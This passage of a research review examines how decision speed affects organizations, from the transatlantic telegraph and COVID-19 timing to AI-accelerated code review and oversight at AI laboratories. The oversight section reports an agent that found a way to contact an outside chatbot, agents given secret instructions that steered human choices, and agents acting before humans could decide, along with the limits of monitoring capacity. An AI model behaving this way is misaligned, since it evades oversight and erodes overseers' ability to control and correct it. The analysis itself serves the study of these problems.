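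The data cannot support this estimate. If decision speed follows a bell curve, only about one human-run firm in 100 million would be 5.6 standard deviations faster than average, so a survey of a few hundred would almost certainly contain none. In Eisenhardt's study, the slowest decision took 12 times as long as the fastest, and even that range came from ten decisions in one unusually turbulent industry.

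Outside the observed range, the benefit of faster decisions could level off. A retailer that already changes its prices before customers notice a shortage gains nothing by changing them sooner, and one that changes them again before seeing any sales figures is guessing. The benefit could also rise abruptly if one firm could finish its plans before a competitor had held a meeting. Slower human firms usually still have time to respond, even if the response is late and costly, but in this case the competitor might lose the chance. A correlation from firms that nearly always had that chance cannot show what would happen without it.

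AI would also gain its speed differently from people, who usually decide faster by analysing less, preparing earlier or settling arguments sooner. An AI with a speed ratio of 50 could do the same amount of analysis in a fiftieth of the time, so the usual trade-off between speed and accuracy might not apply to it. It might still lack the other advantages of Eisenhardt's fast teams, such as experienced advisers and up-to-date knowledge of the business. Decisions also would not come 50 times faster if people still had to approve them.

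The surveys also compare each firm with its competitors, so the correlation is not evidence that average profits would rise if every firm in an industry bought the same AI. If only one firm had it, the gap between that firm and its competitors could be very large. Zap took three months to agree on its alliance, and a rival 50 times faster would have needed less than two days for a similar decision. No company in this research faced a competitor that fast.

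## Natural experiments in which messages or responses became faster or slower

A survey can show that quick companies do better, but good management may explain both their speed and their success. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying natural experiments, in which something outside an organization's control, such as a new cable or a clock change, makes the organization faster or slower.

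Suppose a storm closes the road to half of a bank's branches, and their post arrives a day late. Which branches were delayed had nothing to do with how well they were managed. If profits fall by 10% at the delayed branches and by 4% at the others over the same weeks, a researcher can attribute the extra six percentage points to the late post. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that profits in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. It also assumes that the storm did not affect the delayed branches' profits in any other way. If it also kept customers near those branches at home, the six points would include the effect of lost customers.

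### The transatlantic telegraph

Before 28 July 1866, news crossed the Atlantic by steamship. New York merchants who shipped cotton to Liverpool had to guess what mills there would pay when it arrived, based on prices about ten days old. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, compared the year before the first lasting transatlantic telegraph cable with the year after it, using daily prices, shipments and news arrivals from newspapers in both cities.

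Nobody could have planned their trade around the date the transatlantic telegraph cable began working in 1866. Engineers had been trying to lay a lasting cable for almost ten years, and an 1858 cable had worked for only three weeks. The 1866 cable was the fifth attempt, and the weather determined how fast the ship could lay it.

| | Year before the cable | Year after the cable | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
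| Age of the latest news from Liverpool | 10.0 working days | 1.3 working days | −87% |
| Average price gap between the cities, pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 | −35% |
| Variance of the price gap | 3.36 | 0.25 | −93% |
| Average daily exports, bales | 460 | 632 | +37% |

The variance measures how widely the gap swung from day to day. An episode from 1865 shows why the variance was so large. Around 30 September, Liverpool prices jumped by 12% in two days because mills wanted more cotton. A ship that reached New York on 2 October still carried the Liverpool price from 23 September. News of the jump arrived on 9 October, and New York prices and exports rose at once.

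Steinwender estimates that the cable was worth about 8% of the value of American cotton exports each year, with a margin of error from 4% to 13%. About three quarters of the gain came from sending cotton in the weeks when mills most needed it, and the rest from trading more cotton overall. The estimated increase in exports is less precise than the estimate for prices, with a margin of error from about 7% to about 68%.

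The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of merchants without a cable, so anything else that changed in the summer of 1866 could have affected the results. The American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin. Cotton also became about a quarter cheaper, so the average gap fell only from 16% to 14% of the New York price. But merchants paid most transport costs by weight, so the lower price did not make cotton cheaper to ship, and the gap still fell by 0.91 pence after Steinwender subtracted those costs.

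As a check, Steinwender also used delays caused by bad weather, which slowed some steamships, and by breaks in the cable. Within each of the two years, each extra day of delay was associated with about 15% higher variance, although chance could explain a difference of that size. A stronger check was to test which news traders reacted to. Before the cable, New York prices followed the Liverpool price that the last ship had brought and did not respond to the previous day's Liverpool price, which nobody in New York yet knew. After the cable, they followed the telegraphed price and did not respond to the one a ship would have brought.

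The cable sped up news but not ships. If cotton took two weeks to cross the Atlantic, the time from a change in the Liverpool market to the arrival of extra cotton fell from about 24 days to about 15. News travelled nearly eight times faster, but the whole response was only about 1.6 times faster, as Amdahl's law would predict. The gain was still large because merchants could choose how much cotton to load after hearing the news.

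#### China's telegraph network

Chinese prefectures got the telegraph at different times between the 1880s and 1911, so researchers can compare prefectures that had it with those that didn't yet. *Wiring China* (Hao, Li and Nye) found that the telegraph narrowed differences in rice prices and lowered prices in places hit by floods or drought, where traders could now send grain sooner. *Telegraph and capital market integration* (Hao and Wang, 2026) found that a telegraph connection between two prefectures narrowed the gap between their interest rates by 1.27 percentage points. The effect was larger where transport and institutions were better, which suggests that faster news helps more when people can act on it.

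Gao and Lei (2021), in *Communication Infrastructure and Stabilizing Food Prices*, found that faster news by telegraph made extreme grain prices rarer and reduced the effect of local bad weather on them. But bad weather elsewhere also began to affect prices in connected regions, and prices became more volatile in regions where they had been stable.

### Governments with and without the telegraph

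Historians have often assumed that the telegraph let imperial capitals control distant officials much more closely, because a governor who no longer had to wait weeks for an answer from London could ask permission instead of acting first and explaining later. Fletcher (2012), in *Communicating Empire*, tested this idea for Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) by reading telegrams alongside the colonial government's letters and memos. He also looked at how officials used telegrams during a cholera outbreak, a riot and a bank collapse.

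Fletcher concluded that the telegraph did not transform how the colony was governed. Officials added it to a system of letters and files that continued much as before. Faster messages made less difference to government than to the cotton trade, perhaps because a merchant could act on a single price, while a governor's request often needed background, argument and several people's consent. Fletcher's evidence comes from one colony's archives and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many days the telegraph saved or whether decisions improved.

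The Chinese government continued to function when all the telegraph lines to Beijing were cut or destroyed in May and June 1900, during the Boxer uprising. *The Wire*, a history of the Chinese network, describes how the court kept using its mounted couriers. Officials soon arranged for riders to carry messages between Beijing and the nearest working telegraph stations. Western governments had no such fallback and could no longer exchange telegrams with their envoys in the city.

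*Telegraph, Media, and State Information Capacity* (2025) points out that there is little quantitative research on how communication speed affects what governments can do. The evidence that faster messages improved results is therefore much stronger for markets than for governments.

### Clock changes inside a multinational company

Two colleagues in different time zones can talk only while both are awake and willing to work. *Working Around the Clock* (Chauvin, Choudhury and Fang, 2024) used the autumn clock changes of 2017 to study the effect of losing shared working time. When Houston put its clocks back, its staff lost an hour of shared working time with Moscow, which does not change its clocks, but none with Vancouver, which changed at the same time. Simply comparing near and distant colleagues would be misleading, because distant ones may also speak different languages, and firms tend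 to put people who need to talk in the same place.

The data cover 12,038 employees of one large company in 48 countries over 12 weeks. Chauvin and colleagues estimated how long each pair of employees spent on calls, meetings, chat messages and email, without seeing what anyone said. They compared pairs that lost shared business hours (8 a.m. to 6 p.m.) with pairs whose shared hours stayed the same.

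Pairs whose overlap shrank lost an average of 1.1 hours, or 19% of the typical 5.7 hours, but their live communication fell by only 11%. Their use of email did not change, so they did not replace the lost conversations with email. They made up part of the loss by talking early in the morning or in the evening.

| Pair of employees | Live communication in business hours | Live communication outside them | Total |
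|---|---|---|---|
| Manager and direct report | −19% | +31% | −2% |
| Both in non-routine jobs | −24% | +21% | −5% |
| Members of the same team | −31% | +30% | −15% |
| All other pairs | −24% | +8% | −13% |

Only the 13% fall in total communication in the last row is clearly distinguishable from no change. There were too few same-team pairs for a precise estimate. The pattern still makes sense, since people gave up their evenings mostly for their manager, their team and non-routine problems.

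Before the clocks changed, 13.9% of men's live communication and 8.8% of women's took place outside business hours. The share was 9% in countries that limit the working week to 35–39 hours, and 32% in countries with no legal limit. Yet the study found no clear difference between men and women, or between countries with and without a limit, in how much they increased their out-of-hours work when the clocks changed.

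Clock changes can also disturb sleep or confuse people about meeting times. The University of Oregon's *Daylight saving time linked to lost worker productivity* describes a study of 174,505 users of the programming site GitHub. Their work suffered for up to two weeks after the clocks went forward in spring, but the researchers found no similar effect in autumn, when most cities in the company's data changed their clocks. Pairs who gained an hour of overlap should have been just as confused about meeting times, but they did not communicate less.

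The study measured talk rather than decisions, so it cannot show whether projects finished later. A rough calculation suggests how less overlap in working hours could delay them. If a question comes up at a random moment in a ten-hour day, there is a 57% chance that a colleague with 5.7 hours of overlap is at work. Losing 1.1 hours of overlap lowers that chance to 46%, so about one in five questions that could have been answered immediately must now wait, often until the next day, unless someone works late. The data also stop within a few weeks of the clock changes, so they cannot show whether employees would tire of evening calls or the company would reassign work so that fewer people needed them.

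These results support the idea that human working hours limit organizations, but they also show that a company can speed up somewhat, at least for a few weeks, when employees work in their free time.

### How much difference a week made to COVID-19

Delay does more harm in an epidemic than in a cotton market, because each infected person infects others. A government that waits a week faces an outbreak five times as large if infections double every three days, and twice as large if they double every week.

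Several research teams have modeled the spread of COVID-19 to estimate what would have happened in early 2020 if governments had taken the same measures a week earlier.

- **China.** Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, estimated that there would have been 66% fewer cases by the end of February. Acting three weeks earlier would have prevented 95% of them.
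- **United States.** Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in an early version of *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, estimated 55% fewer deaths by 3 May, or about 36,000.
- **England.** Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, estimated that deaths in the first wave would have fallen from 48,600 to 25,600. The range of uncertainty ran from 15,900 to 38,400.

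Each team simulated these outcomes by fitting a model to the real epidemic, moving the date at which transmission fell, and running the model again. This assumes that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when fewer had seen friends fall ill or hospitals fill up.

It also matters whether government orders caused the change in behaviour. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) used phone location data to compare visits to similar American businesses across boundaries between places with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, but legal restrictions accounted for only seven of those points, because most people had stayed at home by choice. Earlier orders alone might therefore have achieved much less than the models suggest, although an earlier public warning could also have changed people's choices.

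### Observed differences between places

Comparisons of real places give smaller estimates. *Timing of social distancing policies and COVID-19 mortality* (Amuedo-Dorantes, Kaushal and Muchow, 2021) compared American counties by how early they closed businesses or told people to stay at home, relative to the growth of local infections. Each day earlier was associated with a death rate about 1.9% lower. Over seven days, that adds up to a reduction of about 13%, roughly a quarter of the American model's 55%.

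The two figures measure different things. The model moves the whole change in behaviour forward by a week, including what people did out of fear, while the county study estimates the effect of the orders alone. The county figure could also be biased if counties that acted early had more cautious residents, who would have caught the virus less often anyway.

*Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch, 2007) compares the responses of 17 American cities. St. Louis closed schools, churches and theatres two days after its first reported civilian cases, while Philadelphia waited 16 days. Philadelphia's weekly death rate peaked at about eight times that of St. Louis. Across all 17 cities, those that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about half those of the other cities. Their total deaths were only about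 20% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Some cities that acted early had a second wave after they lifted their restrictions.

The timing of these cities' responses was not random. Influenza reached St. Louis more than two weeks after Philadelphia, so officials there knew what to expect. Their success may be due as much to early warning as to quick decisions.

### Whether centralized or less constrained governments did better

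A government with fewer people to consult should be able to act sooner, and many did when COVID-19 spread in early 2020. Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2022), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, found that more centralized European countries introduced restrictions faster. So did countries with less political freedom and less effective governments, perhaps because they doubted that their hospitals could cope. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, found that among rich countries, stronger democracies acted more slowly but were more influenced by what other countries did.

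Acting sooner or more strictly did not always increase compliance. In *Democracy, Culture, and Contagion* (2020), Frey, Chen and Presidente found that autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but that equally strict rules reduced travel about 20% more in democracies. Comparing deaths is harder, because some autocracies published unreliable figures. Countries also differed in age, wealth, geography and how early the virus arrived, and their systems of government were not randomly assigned, so these findings are correlations with many of the same weaknesses as the surveys of executives.

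China's response shows that a quick final decision can hide earlier delays. The authorities confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the virus was spreading between people and closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, three days later. But on 3 January, police in Wuhan had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. The city's mayor later said on state television that local governments needed authorization to release such information. Lai and colleagues estimated that acting three weeks earlier would have prevented nearly all the cases that followed.

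Decision latency includes the time a government takes to notice a problem and admit it. Central control helped China act faster once it had admitted the outbreak, but probably made it slower to notice and admit it. Taiwan, a democracy, began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. It had set up a command centre and emergency powers after the SARS outbreak of 2003, so it had already settled much of the argument about who had authority to act, as the Federal Reserve had by March 2020.

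### When faster responses paid off

In all these settings, speed was most valuable when conditions were changing quickly and people could respond. Cotton merchants gained mainly because they could match their shipments to sudden changes in demand. Chinese grain traders helped most where harvests had failed. A week's difference mattered in March 2020 because infections were multiplying and people could stay at home. It would have mattered much less in a place with no cases or where nobody could afford to stop work.

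People could make up for some of these delays better than others. Employees who lost an hour of overlap could talk in the evening, and a merchant who missed a high price could usually hope for another, but a government that let an outbreak grow fivefold could not undo the infections. How much harm a delay does therefore depends on both its length and whether the damage compounds.

The evidence that speed caused the benefit is weakest for the largest estimated benefit, the halving of deaths, because governments chose when to respond to COVID-19. The cable and the clock changes were outside the control of the people they affected.

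None of the studies shows what happens when one competitor becomes faster and the rest do not. The exchanges in New York and Liverpool posted telegraphed prices in newsrooms where every merchant could read them free, so the cable made the whole trade more efficient without giving any one firm a lead. Governments that responded faster to a virus faced no rival that could plan or speed up in response. The natural experiments support the claims that slow communication holds organizations back and that this can be harmful, but they do not test whether rivals could restrain a much faster actor.

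## Field studies of organizations whose work AI has sped up

In some organizations AI now does much of the writing, but people still have to read, check and approve it. Software companies are a good place to study the effects, because their systems record when a developer proposed each change to the code, who reviewed it and when it was merged into the shared version.

### A company that set out to double its output

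In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure progress in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the shared version. Engineers could use commercial AI coding tools with no spending limit.

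*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output barely changed when the order went out, but rose later as individual developers adopted the tools and got used to them.

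That increase could have had other causes, such as new projects or pressure to meet the target. Comparing AI users with non-users would not show whether AI caused it, because early users had been far more productive than their colleagues before they had the tools. He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each developer's output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

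Economists call this version of the method staggered because developers started using AI in different months. The researchers could therefore make the comparison at many dates, so a single event such as a product launch is unlikely to explain the result. The comparison can still be misleading if developers also changed their habits in other ways in the month they started using AI.

The main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using it, and the rest built up with use. The link with accumulated use is less certain than the initial jump, because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code. The raw figure of 2.09 is higher because it includes increases that developers shared whether or not they used AI. Some of that shared increase may still be due to AI, since automated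 reviewers could have sped up everyone's work.

Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from no gain. The researchers' preferred model gives a comparable average of 22%, which is lower than the 46% figure because it includes each developer's early months with the tools. The researchers think the stricter methods understate the effect, but they describe its size as uncertain.

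Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The increase was larger for new features and bug fixes than for routine maintenance, although nobody measured how useful the additional code was. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance.

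### Where the extra work piled up

By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The last column of the table combines the growth in volume with the shares that He and colleagues report.

| Type of review | Share of all changes before the target | Share by April 2026 | Approximate number for every 100 earlier changes |
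|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% | 89, rising to 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39, rising to 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11, rising to 99 |
| An automated AI reviewer checked it | 19% | 84% | 19, rising to 260 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout. Reviewers also approved many more changes without a comment, and about nine times as many changes went through with no human review. This is good evidence that human attention was the limit, because detailed review per person hardly changed while the amount of code tripled.

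AI increased the company's throughput but did not reduce its latency. The researchers compared changes that the company labelled as AI-written with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written changes took 22% longer from the first saved version to completion. Authors submitted them for review only about 3% sooner after the first save, a measure that leaves out any work done before it. The changes then took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion.

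The company's overall times recovered only when more work bypassed detailed review. Before the surge, nine in ten of the changes that received a written comment from a person were finished within about 63 hours. This rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Queueing theory predicts such delays when reviewers are close to full capacity. For all changes together, the figure peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because a growing share bypassed detailed review.

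### Whether quality suffered

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because something went wrong. Reverts stayed roughly flat as a share of all changes, declining slightly. Developers who had just completed an AI-written change proposed more bug fixes over the following week, but also more new features, so they were probably busier rather than correcting more mistakes.

These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. They do not show that the missing human reviews were unnecessary, because a revert records only a mistake that someone noticed and decided to undo. A security flaw, or working code that nobody understands well enough to modify, may go unnoticed for years. Wang (2026) points out in *Recursive Organization Improvement* that a new review policy also changes which failures become visible. A company that stops looking at routine changes may find few problems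 in them for that reason alone. It could guard against this by having people inspect a random sample of the changes that skipped review.

He and colleagues studied one company, where conditions were unusually favourable because it had many new projects and unlimited AI budgets. They regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The evidence on review is weaker than the evidence on individual output because it follows one company over time, with no other company for comparison. The company might have automated some of its reviews anyway.

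### AI laboratories

Companies that develop AI have gone further in using it for their own work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it added to its shared codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, collects more recent figures that AI laboratories have published about themselves.

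| Measure | Company | Figure | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time | Anthropic | About 30,000 | August |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Anthropic | 26%, up from under 1% in February | August |
| Share of Claude sessions spent waiting for a person | Anthropic | About 80% | October |
| Agent workdays for each human workday in research | OpenAI | 5.7 | November |

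Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. OpenAI's ratio compares amounts of effort, so it doesn't mean the company produces 5.7 times as much research.

The waiting time is the most direct evidence of a human limit. If 80% of a one-hour session were waiting, Claude would work for 12 minutes and wait 48 minutes for someone to reply. A model twice as fast would save six minutes, while a person who replied twice as fast would save 24.

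A session can be waiting while its user is working, however. Someone who runs five such sessions will, on average, have one working at any moment and may be reading the output of the other four. Some sessions may also wait because their user is at lunch or asleep. The figure therefore shows that people determine when most tasks finish, but not how much more the company would produce if everyone replied sooner.

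#### From more code to faster progress

The reported gains shrink as the measure gets closer to a finished result. Anthropic called the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff to estimate how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, and Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

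METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Globaia's summary, METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI.

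Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

These figures cover different periods and measure different things, so their ratio doesn't measure how much human steps slow progress. Human decisions could explain part of the difference between eight and two, but so could wordier code or experiments that have to wait for computer chips. The difference does show that an organization's output of text can grow much faster than its progress.

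When one organization speeds up a step, work can also pile up at other organizations. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in widely used software within a few weeks. The company concluded that the bottleneck in cyber defence had moved from finding flaws to repairing them.

### Decisions that people still make

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used the company's coding agent. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Anthropic describes a similar division in its own research, where people still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

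Pistillo and colleagues report that senior staff and committees at the laboratories also keep the most consequential yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic has told investors that it may require human approval for certain decisions as AI takes on more of its research, but it has not said which ones.

The division of work between people and AI is already shifting. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had steered an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the investigation ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It judged the model's choice better in 51% of cases for Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and in 64% for its best model in April 2026. This is an improvement between models, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement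 than researchers overall, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly.

A person can also keep the right to decide without contributing much judgement. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option. The people the agents advised chose that option 86% of the time. Some might have chosen it anyway, but the high rate of agreement is consistent with busy people mostly accepting the recommendations they are given.

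#### How long it takes to stop an agent

The laboratories use other AI systems to monitor their agents and pass suspicious cases to people. At Anthropic, the monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week. AI filters these further, and people read about 50 of them. At that rate, people would need nearly two years to review 5,000 cases from a single incident, although the company could presumably assign more staff in an emergency.

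OpenAI has published the timing of one incident, in which an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company stopped the agent two and a half hours after that, so nearly 90% of the delay came after human review began. An AI working 50 times as fast as a person could do about 125 hours of human work in those two and a half hours, or roughly three working weeks.

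Faster detection would have made little difference in this incident, although one incident cannot establish a typical response time. The published times do not show whether staff spent the two and a half hours investigating, seeking permission or working out how to shut the agent down.

### Agents that carried on while people thought

In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents write software as a group and make their own working rules. After repeated problems, agents can propose a rule, such as requiring a review whenever a shared part of the program is changed. The system then enforces the rule on every agent that takes on the role it applies to.

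Four members of the research team who had not designed the system tried two ways of taking part in such an organization. In one, they could see the agents' tasks, reviews and rules directly, with an AI secretary to help. In the other, the secretary summarized what was going on and brought them only matters that needed a human decision. All four found the summaries easier to follow.

Better summaries did not solve the problem of speed, because the agents carried on with other work while a person was reading or thinking. An agent with enough authority could even settle the matter the person was considering. The person could prevent this by pausing the whole organization, but it then moved at human speed. Du and colleagues conclude that making an organization easier to understand and giving people time to intervene are separate problems. They suggest compromises, such as letting agents continue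 with work they can undo but making them wait for approval before doing anything irreversible.

Four of the paper's authors ran these trials informally and did not measure how long people took or count how often an agent acted first. The trials are useful mainly for showing how someone with a formal right to decide can lose the chance to use it.

### Coordination problems that remain

Slow people are only one reason that organizations take a long time. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the technical difficulty of a task from its organizational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when a worker has all the necessary information and the authority to act, while organizational difficulty comes from having to get these from other people.

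One of their examples is an employee who must work out the official starting dates of staff who joined through a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. These sources may contradict one another, and some of the information may be confidential. An AI could do the calculation in a second but might still have to wait a week for the consultant to reply.

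Most tests of AI leave out this difficulty. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) and found that only 118 (23%) claimed to include any of the six organizational conditions on their list, such as divided authority or conflicting interests. Most high scores are therefore better evidence of how well a model does a task once someone has given it the information and permission than of how much sooner an organization will finish its work.

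Replacing people with AI agents does not automatically remove the difficulty either. Du and colleagues used a benchmark in which two new features have to work together in the same program. A single agent that wrote both features succeeded in 26 of 47 cases. Two copies of the same model that wrote one feature each succeeded in 13. With Relic's system of rules and reviews, a pair succeeded in 28.

The test involved no waiting for slow human colleagues, so the losses came from dividing the work. The result supports Katja Grace's argument that one fast mind has an advantage over a group because it avoids some of the work of communicating. It also suggests that fast agents will need some of human organizations' procedures, although they may complete them much faster.

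### Three responses to the bottleneck

When one step speeds up and the next can't keep pace, an organization can limit the work entering the slower step, add reviewers, or remove people from that step. Wang gives the example of a team that can draft four changes a day, review five and integrate nine into its product. Drafting is the slowest step, so the team finishes four changes a day. If AI doubles drafting to eight, output rises only to five, because review becomes the slowest step. The table extends Wang's example to the three responses.

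| Response | Changes drafted a day | Changes people review a day | Changes finished a day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | 5 | The backlog grows by 3 a day |
| Ration the input | 5 | 5 | 5 | The team leaves some drafting capacity unused |
| Add reviewers | 8 | 8 | 8 | The team needs 60% more reviewing capacity |
| Remove people from some reviews | 8 | 5 | 8 | Three changes a day get no human review |

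With no response, the backlog reaches 60 changes after 20 working days, and a new change has to wait 12 days for a review.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five papers for its 2027 meeting and required a video explaining each paper, because AI had made it much easier to write papers without understanding them. The conference's public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as each of the two previous meetings received. A limit per author doesn't cap the total, since more people can submit, but there might have been even more papers without it.

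Rationing submissions protects the quality of review and makes authors choose their best work. But it also loses some of the work AI could have produced, and the limit may exclude one author's good sixth paper while admitting another's poor first one. A company under pressure from faster rivals would probably find such a limit harder to accept than a conference does.

**Adding reviewers** keeps both the extra output and the human check, but people take time to hire and train. The company that He and colleagues studied would have needed about 3.1 times as many reviewers to maintain its earlier coverage without increasing each person's load, but it had 1.5 times as many. New reviewers have to learn the code before they can spot subtle mistakes.

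AI reviewers are much easier to add. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code, and estimated that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. People had missed those bugs, so an automated reviewer helps when it works alongside them. It would have missed the other two thirds, which is a reason for caution about replacing human reviewers with it. As in a chain of vetoes, extra reviewers also help less if their mistakes are not independent. Wang notes that public records may not show whether two reviewers agree because they make the same errors or because one copied the other. Having them judge separately prevents copying, but they may still make the same mistakes.

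**Removing people from the step** gives the largest gain in speed, and the software company relied on it heavily. Pistillo and colleagues cite Amdahl's law in predicting that competition will push AI laboratories to do the same.

How much is lost by removing people depends on what replaces them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that text full-time. Nobody had to read it all, because a computer could check the finished proof step by step. People still needed to check that it proved the intended statement, which is a far smaller job.

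Few business decisions can be checked that reliably. A program can pass all its tests and still do something its users didn't want, and no software can verify that a merger is a good idea. Without a reliable check, the case for removing people is strongest when mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse. It is therefore stronger for choosing a colour on a web page than for deleting customer records, where a mistake is slow to show up and hard to reverse.

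Organizations that keep human reviewers need to know whether they would catch a serious mistake. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate errors among the agents' work and counting how many get past both the software and the human reviewers. American airport security does something similar by showing images of fake weapons on the screens of staff who inspect luggage. Apollo Research has run such tests on the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no laboratory has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

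## Financial markets and computer networks, where machines already act faster than people

For more than a decade, machines in stock trading and network security have reacted too fast for people to follow. A trading computer can respond to a new price in about ten microseconds (millionths of a second), while a person needs about a quarter of a second to see a signal and press a key. The computer is about 25,000 times faster at this simple task, more than twice the 10,000-fold speedup in Bostrom's example of an emulated brain. These two fields give some evidence of what speed alone does, because their machines are fast but not otherwise clever.

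### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The sharpest early fall was in E-mini futures, contracts that trade only electronically and whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon from trading records. The table draws on their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) and on their final report, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length.

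| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them as the price falls |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are down to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's software pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
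| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 individual shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price |
| About 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The fund company had set its program to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When other traders became nervous and traded more, the program sold faster. According to the regulators' final report, the sale took about 20 minutes on 6 May, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

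The worst moment was too short for anyone to react. CME Group, which runs the exchange, said in an account published by the SEC that the price dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second. The last six points went in five milliseconds, as falling prices set off stop orders, which are instructions to sell if a price drops below a chosen level. More stop orders were waiting at lower prices, but the exchange's software followed a preset rule and stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through until an auction set a new price.

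CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to return with buy orders. This can't be proved from one recovery, since the price might have turned anyway. But many individual shares and funds had no such pause and kept falling while the E-mini recovered, and a few traded for one cent. They also differed from the E-mini in other ways, particularly in trading on several exchanges at once, each with its own rules.

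High-speed traders did not start the crash and could not stop it. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade over four days and found that these firms traded much the same way during the collapse as on the days before. They and the slower market makers bought some of what the fund company was selling, but their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the company wanted to sell.

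### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, a single firm, Knight Capital, had a similar accident with no automatic pause to stop it. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

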